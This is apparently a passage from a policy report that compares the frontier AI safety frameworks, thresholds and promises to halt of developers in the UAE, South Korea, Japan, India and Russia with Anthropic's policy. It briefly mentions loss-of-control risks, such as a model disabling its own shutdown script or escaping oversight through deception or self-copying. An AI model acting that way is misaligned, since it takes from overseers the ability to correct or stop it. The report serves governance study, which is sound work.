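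By October 2025, G42 had assigned the same duties to a committee for frontier models and sensitive uses, which approves such uses before deployment. A different body, the Responsible AI Review Committee, can halt a project "in extreme cases", and a third group, the Responsible AI Team, signs off on projects. G42 describes the review committee as independent of the teams whose work it reviews, and the committee's authority to stop work is more explicit than anything Alibaba or DeepSeek has disclosed. But an outsider would still find it hard to tell who would make the final decision on the model in the example above.

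Some of this structure was new or unfinished. The Executive Council, the group's top oversight body, had written terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had barely started work eight months after the framework came out. G42 had planned to set up its governance structures, basic security and capability definitions in the first six months, and expand red-teaming and monitoring in the next six.

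G42 also promised annual outside reviews, which in October 2025 it still described as governance audits that it "will conduct". Such audits can check whether the right committee met and kept records, but they may not include model testing. Employees and business partners can raise concerns anonymously through a hotline run by an outside company, whereas reviewers found no whistleblowing channel at Zhipu. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 25% on whether it has a dedicated risk executive, a governance measure on which the median score among twelve companies was zero.

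Managers can ask for exceptions to G42's general policy on responsible AI. Exceptions need advance approval, and for a temporary one someone must take responsibility for restoring compliance. The frontier framework is one of the 23 initiatives through which G42 carries out the policy, and G42's description of the exception process doesn't exclude it. An exception to a biology safeguard, unlike a harmless one for a missing privacy form, would defeat the purpose of having a threshold.

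### Which models it covers, and what G42 has published

The framework applies to G42's frontier models, but the company has not published a list of them. Its best-known language model is Jais, which specialises in Arabic. G42 keeps an internal repository of all the models it is developing, starting from the design phase, and sends those it classes as high-risk or frontier for extra review. Since 2023 the most capable models have all been American, so G42 could reasonably class everything it has built so far as below the frontier. In that case, the framework would be a sensible plan for future models.

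Alongside the framework, G42 launched an X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform that compares models on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its scores could help outsiders see which models are more dangerous, but they can't show whether a model has reached G42's thresholds unless G42 states which score corresponds to a novice being able to build a weapon. The transparency report's account of the framework covers committees, safeguard levels and audits, but includes no test results for any named model. G42 plans to update the report every year, so later editions could include such results.

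G42 has separate procedures for other companies' models. Vendors answer a checklist of more than 40 questions covering subjects such as legal compliance, training data, privacy and bias testing. The questions are useful to a software buyer, but a vendor could answer them all well without knowing whether its model helps with weapons. The review committee assesses vendors' systems as well as G42's own, so it could ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests.

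The framework is harder to apply when G42 takes another developer's open-weight model and trains it further. As Zhipu's experience with GLM-5.3 showed, test results for the original model may no longer be accurate after further training. For the framework to be meaningful in such cases, G42 has to test the finished model as if it had built it from scratch.

When G42 supplies a model to a customer, it can attach conditions, which it calls flow-down requirements. These may limit what the customer uses the model for, or require the customer to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The requirements are contractual, so they don't bind someone who obtains the weights without signing a contract.

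### The Technology Innovation Institute and Falcon

In The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024), Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, called for keeping "trustworthiness and safety at the core" of AI development. According to Computer Weekly, the institute's work covers AI safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks. This work may include serious research, but it is not a public statement of which results would stop a release.

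The first Falcon model came out in 2023. The institute publishes the weights and has set up a Falcon Foundation to promote open-source AI, partly so that users depend less on outside vendors. It released Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, but later generations have the institute's own licence, which adds an acceptable use policy. The institute can object to misuse under this policy, but the policy does not give it a way to detect misuse.

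Customers can also use Falcon through Amazon's cloud. Amazon (2025) said that it already offered several of the models on SageMaker JumpStart, its service for deploying ready-made models. Under its own frontier safety framework, Amazon promises to withhold only models "developed by Amazon" that exceed the framework's thresholds. Falcon models on Amazon's servers therefore fall outside that framework, and the institute has none of its own. Amazon could still suspend a customer who broke its terms of service.

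Publishing a framework would probably require little extra work from the institute at present. Under rules like G42's, it would have to show before each release that the model needed only level 1 safeguards, which should be easy for a Falcon model well behind the frontier. The institute might argue that such a model isn't "frontier AI" as the Seoul text defines it, but G42 could have made the same argument and still published a framework.

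### Conditions attached to chips and investment

Outsiders have more leverage over Gulf developers through American conditions than through the developers' own documents. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a binding assurance agreement on security and responsible AI, after consulting the American and Emirati governments. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

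In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a state-owned Saudi company founded that May. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors if it met security and reporting requirements. The US government can enforce these terms by refusing the next licence, but nobody has comparable power over G42 if it fails to meet one of its own safeguard levels.

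American officials set the export terms mainly to keep advanced chips, and access to them, from reaching China. A developer could pass every inspection of its data centres and still publish a model that helps a novice make a pathogen. The export terms and safety frameworks overlap most on theft, because a data centre that keeps intruders away from its chips also protects the model weights stored there.

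The US terms on chips also apply to companies that have made no commitments about their models. Humain, which offers the Arabic language model ALLaM, was founded a year after the Seoul summit and did not later sign the commitments made there. METR's December 2025 list included no framework from the company, and its obligations to the US government covered its chips but not its decisions about releasing models.

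## Safety frameworks of South Korean developers

Two South Korean companies, Naver and Samsung, signed the Seoul commitments. Naver acted first, publishing its framework on 17 June 2024, less than a month after the summit and almost eight months before the deadline. In July 2026 it issued a second version, dropping most of the features that had made the first a frontier safety framework. Samsung has published a different kind of document, as have Kakao and LG AI Research. All four companies have also been subject to a national AI law since January 2026.

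### How Naver's 2024 framework defines and times its checks

Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as using AI to develop hazardous biochemical weapons or otherwise using it against its original purpose. Read literally, the definition of misuse is broad enough to include using a shopping assistant to write an essay.

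Naver's definition of loss of control describes a final catastrophe, whereas a developer needs to recognise earlier signs, such as a model that disables its own shutdown script. Naver says it looks for "signs of alarm" but doesn't list any.

To manage the risk of loss of control, Naver uses a "risk assessment scale" that mostly sets when AI systems should be evaluated. The scale divides AI into hyperscale, frontier and future systems. Only frontier systems, the most capable ones that exist now or will in the next few years, have an evaluation cycle. Naver aims to assess them every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It suggests training compute as an indicator of performance.

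If Naver assesses a model in January that took 10²⁴ calculations to train, and finishes a successor in February that took 6 × 10²⁴, it should assess the successor immediately. If the successor took 5 × 10²⁴, the assessment could wait until April, and the scale doesn't require Naver to delay the release until then. The amount of computing used in training is also a rough guide to a model's ability, as GLM-5.3's unexpected gain in cyber skills showed.

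The scale's larger weakness is that it specifies when Naver should test but not what to test, which results would be bad, or how to respond to them. A strict reader could conclude that Naver has committed only to a quarterly meeting about loss of control.

### The risk matrix

To assess misuse risk, Naver staff consider together whether a system has a general or special purpose and whether its need for safety guardrails (which other companies call safeguards) is low or high.

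| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until additional safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Naver gives biochemical weaponisation as its example of a special use, and in its press release it mentioned systems for developing biochemical materials. A general-purpose chatbot should not offer such abilities to ordinary users, so if testers found that one could guide someone through making a pathogen, Naver would have to block that ability before release.

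Teams from across Naver judge the need for safeguards by estimating the probability of risks over the system's life. Naver gives no number or test result that separates low probability from high, which is why METR found no capability thresholds in its framework. Other companies are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave every company it graded less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

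The instruction not to deploy, in the bottom-right cell of the matrix, is the strongest in the document, but it may not be permanent. Elsewhere Naver writes that it will deploy a system once it has sufficiently reduced the risks, so a manager could treat the instruction as a delay. The matrix also governs only deployment, so Naver could keep training a system that it had decided not to release.

### One military model in the matrix

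In 2026, Naver Cloud unveiled HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model for the South Korean military. OECD's *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes it as a multimodal model for real-time analysis on equipment such as drones and tactical vehicles, and records no harm so far. The classification below applies Naver's published rules and is not a decision Naver has announced.

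Battlefield analysis is a special purpose, so Naver's matrix rules out an ordinary public release. The next step depends on how the armed forces use the model. If it sorts drone images for an analyst who checks each one, Naver's staff might judge the need for safeguards to be low, and the company could then supply the model only to the military.

If a drone acts on the model's output without waiting for a person, a misread image could kill civilians, so the need for safeguards is high and Naver should not deploy the model. The weights are the same whether or not a person reviews the output, so a customer could switch from one use to the other after delivery. Naver would find out only through its contract or its monitoring.

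### What changed in version 2.0

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) on 7 July 2026 and relabeled the 2024 text as a "Beta". Naver now assesses services instead of models, arguing that its products combine several models, some from other companies, and that one model can pose different risks in different services. This is a fair point, since a framework for Naver's own models would not cover another company's model inside its search engine. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports that Naver had already applied the new review process to AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June.

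Naver's new list of risks has nine categories, covering harm to physical safety, harm to economic value and unjust discrimination for each of three groups, namely users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". A second matrix sorts services by domain, scope and expected impact. Its "special domain" covers the areas where AI is classified as high-impact under South Korea's AI Basic Act. The strictest response is to assess a service's impact before launch and keep evaluating it afterwards.

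Naver no longer includes loss of control in its categories, and it has dropped the three-month cycle, the sixfold trigger and the instruction not to deploy. It still says that safety evaluations determine whether a service meets its standards, which implies that some services could fail, but it doesn't publish the standards or say what happens when a service fails.

The AI Basic Act exempts AI used solely for defence, and defence is not one of its high-impact areas, so the military model would probably fall in Naver's general domain. Even if the model's expected impact were high, Naver would only have to establish suitable safety measures in advance. Under the 2024 matrix, Naver could not have deployed the autonomous version at all.

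Naver's safety governance has improved. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Center with some independence from the teams that run its services, and the board's risk management committee makes the final decisions. Naver also promises to consult independent experts and report regularly on its safety work. At the end of the document, it acknowledges that agents now reason and act on users' behalf, and says it will examine whether this creates new risks. Loss of control would be an obvious risk to include in that review.

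It is unclear whether the 2024 rules still apply. Lee calls version 2.0 an update, and Naver doesn't expressly withdraw the earlier rules. The copy of the 2024 rules on Naver's website names the AI Safety Center as its manager, so someone edited it after March 2026. If version 2.0 has replaced the 2024 rules, South Korea no longer has a published company framework for severe risks from frontier models, and METR's assessment of Naver is out of date.

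### Samsung, Kakao and LG

The other three developers have all published safety documents, but none has set a threshold for severe risk or promised to halt a model.

| Developer | Document | Type | Threshold for severe risk | Promise to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, 2024 | Frontier safety framework | None, only triggers for re-evaluation | Deployment only |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework 2.0, 2026 | Framework for services | None | None |
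| Samsung | AI Safety Framework, 2025 | Framework for on-device AI | None | None |
| Kakao | AI Safety Initiative, 2024 | Guidelines and ethics principles | None | None |
| LG AI Research | Accountability report, 2026 | Annual report | None in its safety governance | None in its safety governance |

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is for AI that runs on phones, appliances and other devices. Samsung checks the quality and privacy of training data, tests models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has a red team attack them. If the testers find a vulnerability, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators then plan another assessment. This is a sensible process for fixing products, but it doesn't cover a model with a dangerous ability that Samsung can't remove. However, small models on phones are unlikely to be the first to help a novice build a weapon.

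Samsung also describes its promise differently from the British government. On its *AI Ethics* web page, updated in June 2026, the company says it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge and fulfilled it, partly by announcing this framework. That pledge is separate from the Seoul commitments and dated a day later. In the preamble to AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), companies acknowledge their role in fostering the AI industry and supporting social progress. Samsung also signed the stricter Seoul commitments, as Daum's *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul* confirms. Samsung could argue that it has no frontier model, but it would still owe the public an explanation of why the promised thresholds are missing.

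Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, did not sign the Seoul commitments. It launched its AI Safety Initiative in October 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*. The initiative consists of ethics principles from 2023, a repeated cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks, and three levels of review. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* separates technical risks from ethical ones by whether an AI or a person caused them. This distinction helps the company decide who should fix a problem, but some risks involve both causes, such as a model helping a person make a weapon.

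Kakao's most practical contribution is Kanana Safeguard, a set of three models released in May 2025 that check whether AI-generated content is safe (Kakao, 2025). The models are open source, work best in Korean, and allow commercial use. Another company could add them to a service it runs on an open-weight model.

LG AI Research's latest annual report, the *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), contains far more evidence than the other companies' documents. It describes a list of 226 risks, 36 of which belong to a "Future Risk" group that includes loss of AI control. LG wrote five criteria for each risk and counts a model's answer as inappropriate if it violates any of them. LG built a test of 2,260 questions, with at least ten for each risk, and used it to compare its K-EXAONE model with three other open-weight models.

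| Model | Developer | Score on all risks | Score on Future Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 66.2 | 54.7 |

LG wrote the list of risks, the questions and the criteria for this test, even though it calls the test independent validation. It also trained EXAONE on weaknesses that its red teams had found using the same list, which gave EXAONE an advantage. The differences among the other three models are more informative because LG trained none of them. The test measures only how models answer, so even these differences don't show what the models can do.

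A model's good answers offer limited protection once LG has released it for download. Users had downloaded LG's EXAONE models more than 8.8 million times by December 2025.

LG's internal reviews are better documented than most. In 2025 it assessed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks, most of which involved data problems such as copyright or unrepresentative samples. It carried out 82% of the planned measures and attributes the unfinished 18% mainly to postponed projects and work it moved to later phases. Staff rank each problem by priority, assign someone to fix it and check the result at the end, but none of the review's five stages includes a rule for stopping a project.

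### Duties under the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is mainly meant to promote the AI industry. According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, the government and companies wanted minimal regulation, while civil society groups pressed for stronger safety measures. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative or high-impact AI, label generated output, and clearly mark synthetic content that people could mistake for reality.

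The Act places extra duties on developers of models that exceed a computing threshold. According to Chambers, they must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, run a risk management system, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry would learn a good deal from these reports, which would need more information than LG's or Naver's current documents contain. But these duties don't specify a result that would require a company to withhold its model.

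The Act leaves the threshold to an enforcement decree, which the ministry's 2025 draft set at 10²⁶ calculations in training. No known Korean model comes close. A common approximation puts training computation at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, so LG would have needed about 70 trillion tokens to reach the threshold even if every parameter had worked on every token. K-EXAONE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so LG would have needed even more tokens.

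The penalties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry said before the Act took effect that it would not impose fines for at least a year. The possibility of a public order to correct a failure probably matters more to companies of this size than the fine.

The rules on high-impact AI depend on use instead of size. They cover ten areas:

- energy supply
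- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- decisions such as hiring and lending
- transport
- public services
- the assessment of schoolchildren

Companies can ask the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, but an OhmyNews column reported in autumn 2026 that the ministry had received only about ten requests. The ministry is revising its guideline and aims to finish in January 2027. The column also criticises the approach because the law regulates each area separately, while agents move between areas.

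The gap is wider for general-purpose models. A chatbot that helps a novice make a pathogen isn't making decisions about patients, loans or power stations, so it may not count as high-impact. If it also took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the Act's safety duties for large models don't apply either. Naver's 2024 matrix would have required the company to hold such a chatbot back, so the matrix's possible replacement matters more than it would in a country whose law covered the same risk.

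### The safety institute and the national models

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national management: models that could help people make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. The institute classifies risks, develops evaluation methods with companies and universities, and builds test data and tools. Its account of this work doesn't mention any power to block a model's release.

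In January 2025, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would start building a risk management system that year with companies including LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. He argued that even AI companies don't fully understand the dangers hidden in their models. The institute has also worked with Singapore on principles for managing the risks of agents, OhmyNews reports, though South Korea still has no national system for agents' identities and permissions.

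The institute's assessment page has no scores for Korean models, so public evidence about them comes mostly from their developers. Naver tested its model before LG did. Asia Economy's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reported in April 2024 that the model compared well on safety and that Naver planned to bring in outside researchers to attack it. Neither company's test shows whether a Korean model could help with a weapon once someone had removed its refusals.

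The government is meanwhile paying for larger models. Its AI action plan for 2026–2028 aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and its 12 fields include securing AI models, reforming regulation and strengthening defence with AI. The science ministry also runs a competition to develop national foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. LG announced on 18 August 2026 that K-EXAONE had passed the second assessment after more than tripling in scale, according to Asia Economy's *LG 'K-EXAONE' Passes Second Indigenous AI Foundation Model Assessment*.

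The programme could change which companies the Act's safety duties cover, though it leaves the Act's wording unchanged. The new K-EXAONE has more than 700 billion parameters, if that is what "scale" refers to. It would cross the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for each token, or several times as many if it is still a mixture of experts. One or two more increases of this size, with matching growth in training data, could produce the first South Korean model subject to the large-model rules.

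The same ministry would then judge the developer's safety report and have a stake in the model's success. This is a conflict of interest, but the ministry's role in the programme also gives it a stronger tool than a $20,000 fine. It could require companies to take dangerous-capability tests by the safety institute in order to pass the next assessment and stay in the programme, whatever the size of their models.

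## Self-governance by developers in Japan, India, Russia and other countries

Developers in Japan, India and Russia did not sign the Seoul commitments but have made other kinds of promises. Japanese companies answer a public questionnaire about how they manage AI risks. A few Indian companies have joined a short pledge on usage data and language testing, and Russian companies have signed an ethics code written by an alliance of large domestic firms. None of these texts sets a threshold for severe risk.

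### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, its ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code recommends 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and authenticating content (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

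The code's first action lists several severe risks that developers should watch for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber skills, and models that copy themselves. But the code doesn't define an unacceptable test result or specify when a developer should stop.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework, with 39 questions in seven sections, to show how companies apply the code. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* requires companies to explain how they classify risks "such as unreasonable risks", how they test whether a system is ready to leave development, and how they protect model weights. None of the questions mentions weapons or self-copying models, so a company can complete the form without discussing the most serious risks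 in the code.

At a meeting on the scheme, a Japanese official said it aimed to build trust through voluntary disclosure, and that this trust would lead to business value (University of Tokyo, 2026). For that to happen, customers must be able to rely on the companies' answers and compare them, which is difficult at present. The OECD publishes submissions without verifying them, and it warns that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code. Bogen and colleagues found that the early reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Some companies described their general practices, while others mixed these with details of particular models. University of Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but the proposal met objections.

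### Which Japanese companies filed

Seven Japanese companies filed reports by the end of April 2025: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. ABEJA and Hitachi followed in November. Japan accounts for nine of the 25 first-round reports, more than any other country. Almost any organisation that uses advanced AI can file. South Korea's only first-round report, for example, came from a preparatory school.

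In May 2026 the OECD released a second version with separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI. According to the OECD (2026), the new version also takes account of AI agents. By 19 November, six of the nine Japanese companies had filed again, along with two newcomers, Ubie and Cognisant. ABEJA, Preferred Networks and SoftBank had pledged to use the new version, but the OECD's list showed no new report from them. The OECD accepts reports at any time, but the three appear to have missed the 1 September cut-off for its next review.

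### What four companies said about severe risks

NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the more detailed filings from Japanese companies that train their own language models. The table compares it with the 2025 reports of the same title by SoftBank, NEC and Preferred Networks.

| Company | How it grades risk | Tests before release | Response to a bad result |
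|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | Three levels, based on use: unacceptable, high and limited | Outside red team for public language models | Preventive steps such as warning users |
| SoftBank | Four levels, based on use, sector, number of users and revenue | Manual attacks and automated tests for harmful output, bias and privacy | No release if a service misses the company's standards |
| NEC | By following data through the system's life | Security checklists, penetration tests and a bias check | Developers and business divisions discuss countermeasures |
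| Preferred Networks | Government and industry guidelines | Red-teaming of language models "under consideration" | Planned feedback into the model's training |

SoftBank's rule comes closest to the conditional halt in a frontier safety framework. It covers commercial services but not continued training, and SoftBank doesn't publish the standards a service has to meet. SoftBank's grading also starts from the product, as TC260's does, so a service could get a low risk grade even if its underlying model has a dangerous skill.

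NTT's "unacceptable" level has the same problem. The company based its definitions on the EU's AI Act and Japanese government guidelines, which largely classify systems by use. An outside red team might find a dangerous ability that the checklist missed, but NTT doesn't specify which subjects the testers cover.

NTT and Preferred Networks never mention weapons or loss of control in their answers. SoftBank and NEC don't mention them in their sections on identifying and managing risk. NEC treats AI risk largely as a branch of information security. Before shipping a system, it uses CVSS, a standard score for the severity of software flaws. CVSS measures how badly an attacker could damage the system, but not how much the system could help an attacker damage something else.

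Disclosure is also uneven. NEC keeps its detailed AI rules confidential. Preferred Networks discloses test results only when a contract requires it, though it has published information on the training data for its PLaMo 100B model. NTT keeps its data sources private. The OECD (2025) found more advanced practices among larger technology companies in the first round, but even a large company's report can omit the severe risks listed in the code.

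### Japan's law on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed its AI Act on 28 May 2025. According to the government's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, businesses "shall cooperate" with government measures, and Japan aims to be the friendliest country in the world for developing and using AI.

Japan's Act contains no penalties, whereas South Korea's allows small fines. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, Article 16 lets the government give guidance to a company that doesn't meet its obligations and, if necessary, publish its name. Public criticism could worry a telecoms company such as NTT or SoftBank, which depends on the trust of corporate customers and regulators, but a foreign developer with little business in Japan would have less to lose.

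In December 2025 Japan's government approved a national AI plan and guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. Officials could use these and the Hiroshima AI Process reports to ask companies about dangerous abilities in their models, without a change in the law. But a company that answered and released its model anyway would face, at most, public criticism.

### India's guidelines and the New Delhi commitments

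India's technology ministry, MeitY, has also chosen a voluntary approach. Its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, released on 5 November 2025, combine existing law, voluntary measures for emerging risks, and "techno-legal" tools, which build legal requirements into the technology itself. According to Mondaq's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*, the ministry thinks existing rules can deal with many AI risks but may consider amending laws to fill gaps.

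An AI Governance Group and an expert committee are to oversee the work. India's AI Safety Institute is responsible for safety research and technical validation, so it is the natural body to run dangerous-capability evaluations. But India's guidelines let companies decide whether to adopt voluntary measures, so the institute may have trouble testing a model whose developer doesn't cooperate.

On 19 February 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies made at the India AI Impact Summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as a pair of safety commitments. The first is to improve understanding of how people use AI. In LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, Vaishnaw says this will involve anonymised and aggregated data,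 which could inform policy on matters such as jobs. The second is to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations so that AI works well across languages and cultures.

Neither commitment concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so they are safety commitments only in a loose sense. The language commitment could still help. If a model refused 95% of harmful requests in English but only 60% in Tamil, testers working only in English would miss the gap. That matters in India, where hundreds of millions of people don't speak English. But the companies have promised to evaluate their models, not to fix any gap or delay a release. They could also keep the promise by testing general abilities, such as translation or answering exam questions.

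Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) lists leading frontier companies and several Indian developers among the signatories. The Indian names include Sarvam and Soket, along with "Bharatjan" and "Yani", which are probably misspellings of BharatGen and Gnani.

The governments at the summit signed a separate declaration, which doesn't bind companies. According to TIME, the summits began as a forum for coordinating action on threats from advanced AI. The Seoul commitments, which came out of that series, included thresholds and promises to halt. The New Delhi text is a step back from these, at least for companies that signed only in New Delhi. If a company signed both, its Seoul commitments still apply.

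As far as public documents show, neither Sarvam nor Soket has published a framework for severe risks or filed a Hiroshima report. Infosys is the only Indian company on the OECD's list, with reports in December 2025 and October 2026. It is mainly an IT services company, so its filings are weak evidence of how India's model developers would handle a dangerous result.

### Russia's ethics code and generative AI declaration

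Russia's largest AI developers helped create the AI Alliance, which writes their ethical rules. According to TASS, Sberbank's head, Herman Gref, announced the Alliance with six founding companies, including Sberbank and Yandex. A senior Sberbank executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, chairs its supervisory board. In an Alliance post, he describes the members as the main foundation of Russia's "sovereign AI" and cites Yandex's Alice AI models as an example.

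The alliance's AI Code of Ethics is voluntary and covers AI systems from development to use. Its principles include fairness, transparency, safety and putting people first. According to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice*, more than 900 organisations had signed by 2025, and each signatory appoints an ethics officer to see that it follows the code. These officers can raise concerns, but their employers decide whether to act on them.

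The number of signatories is a poor guide to severe risk, because universities, public bodies and companies that only use AI can also sign the code. The number of foreign signatories is also uncertain. The Global Digital Forum article gives more than 50 international companies, while AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) gives more than 80. The second figure may include the 33 organisations from 22 countries that joined at the forum that year.

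One clause of the code addresses loss of control. It recommends that signatories work together to identify ways of creating "strong" AI, meaning general systems that could match people, and to prevent the threats they may pose. It also says the state should control the use of strong AI. This is more explicit than anything in the New Delhi commitments, but the code doesn't explain how to recognise strong AI or what a developer should do if it thinks it has built it.

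In March 2024 Sber, as Sberbank now calls itself, joined Yandex, MTS AI and several universities in adopting a declaration on generative AI. MTS AI lists the declaration's principles as safety, transparency, ethical treatment of sensitive topics, action against abuse and false information, and teaching users what models can and can't do. These mostly concern what a chatbot tells ordinary users. The principle on abuse could cover requests for help with a weapon, but the published summary doesn't mention weapons or any model capability that would stop a release.

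ITMO University, which adopted the declaration, says it adds detail to the ethics code. The university's rector, Vladimir Vasilyev, prefers recommendations made in advance to bans imposed after mistakes. This approach is reasonable for a misleading chatbot, which a company can correct, but works less well for published model weights, which it can't recall.

The AI Alliance has also written a *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them* with the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, a state security agency. The declaration sets out ethical principles for developers. The state's involvement could give it more weight than the other two texts, but it covers only civilian systems, which excludes military AI, where a failure could be especially dangerous.

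### Whether a frontier framework would matter yet

For most models built in these countries, a safety framework would probably change little today. NTT designed its flagship model, tsuzumi 2, to run on a single graphics processor, and promotes the model's handling of Japanese business documents (NTT, 2026). *NTT版LLM tsuzumi 2 進化のポイント* (木下, 2025), a presentation by NTT's head of research planning, describes Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as 2.3 times the size of tsuzumi 2. That implies tsuzumi 2 has about 30 billion parameters, while Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. A model that small is unlikely to be the first to cross a capability threshold for weapons or cyberattacks.

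There is less evidence on Indian and Russian models. The tests published by CAISI and UK AISI have mostly covered American and Chinese ones. Vedyakhin's claim about sovereign AI concerns independence from foreign suppliers, which does not require a model to be strong.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, filed one of the earliest Hiroshima reports in March 2025 but had not filed another by 19 November 2026. No Singaporean organisation appears on the OECD's list. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, so its developers can start from a much stronger model than they could train alone.

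The best reason for developers in smaller ecosystems to write thresholds now is that a company in Tokyo or Bengaluru could download GLM-5.3, train it further and have a model with serious cyber capabilities within weeks. Under the second version of the Hiroshima questionnaire, that company might describe itself as an application developer and answer only the questions for that role. NTT said in 2025 that its document-search systems used existing models without further training, and that it would discuss the security issues if that changed.

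A developer that only adapts other companies' models wouldn't need a long safety framework. It could test its finished model for weapons and cyber skills, compare the results with the original model's, and state in advance how large an increase would keep it from releasing the new weights. Many of the 65 criteria that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used to grade company frameworks would be excessive for such a developer.

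## How the frameworks compare with those of US developers

G42's framework now contains a firmer promise to stop than the current policy of Anthropic, which published the first such framework in 2023. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since METR compared those of twelve companies in December 2025, and OpenAI has announced it will rewrite its own.

### The American texts in late 2026

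Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version to include this promise, which the company dropped in version 3.0. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the British research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

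Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, lists the company's own plans alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but commits the company only to its own plans. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, though it concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument has some force, but any developer can use it, including one in Beijing that points to Anthropic.

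Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving "highly capable" models, its term for those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own models, it will delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if one rival is close behind and careless. This evidence is harder to get when a rival publishes no framework, so Chinese developers that don't publish one could weaken Anthropic's commitment.

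Outside those situations, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that loss of control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. Anthropic's policy now relies mostly on the company's willingness to do so.

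This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic and G42 both signed. Clause IV, which commits signatories to halt under certain conditions, makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that signatories set their own thresholds, but G42's text on halting development is closer to what both companies promised.

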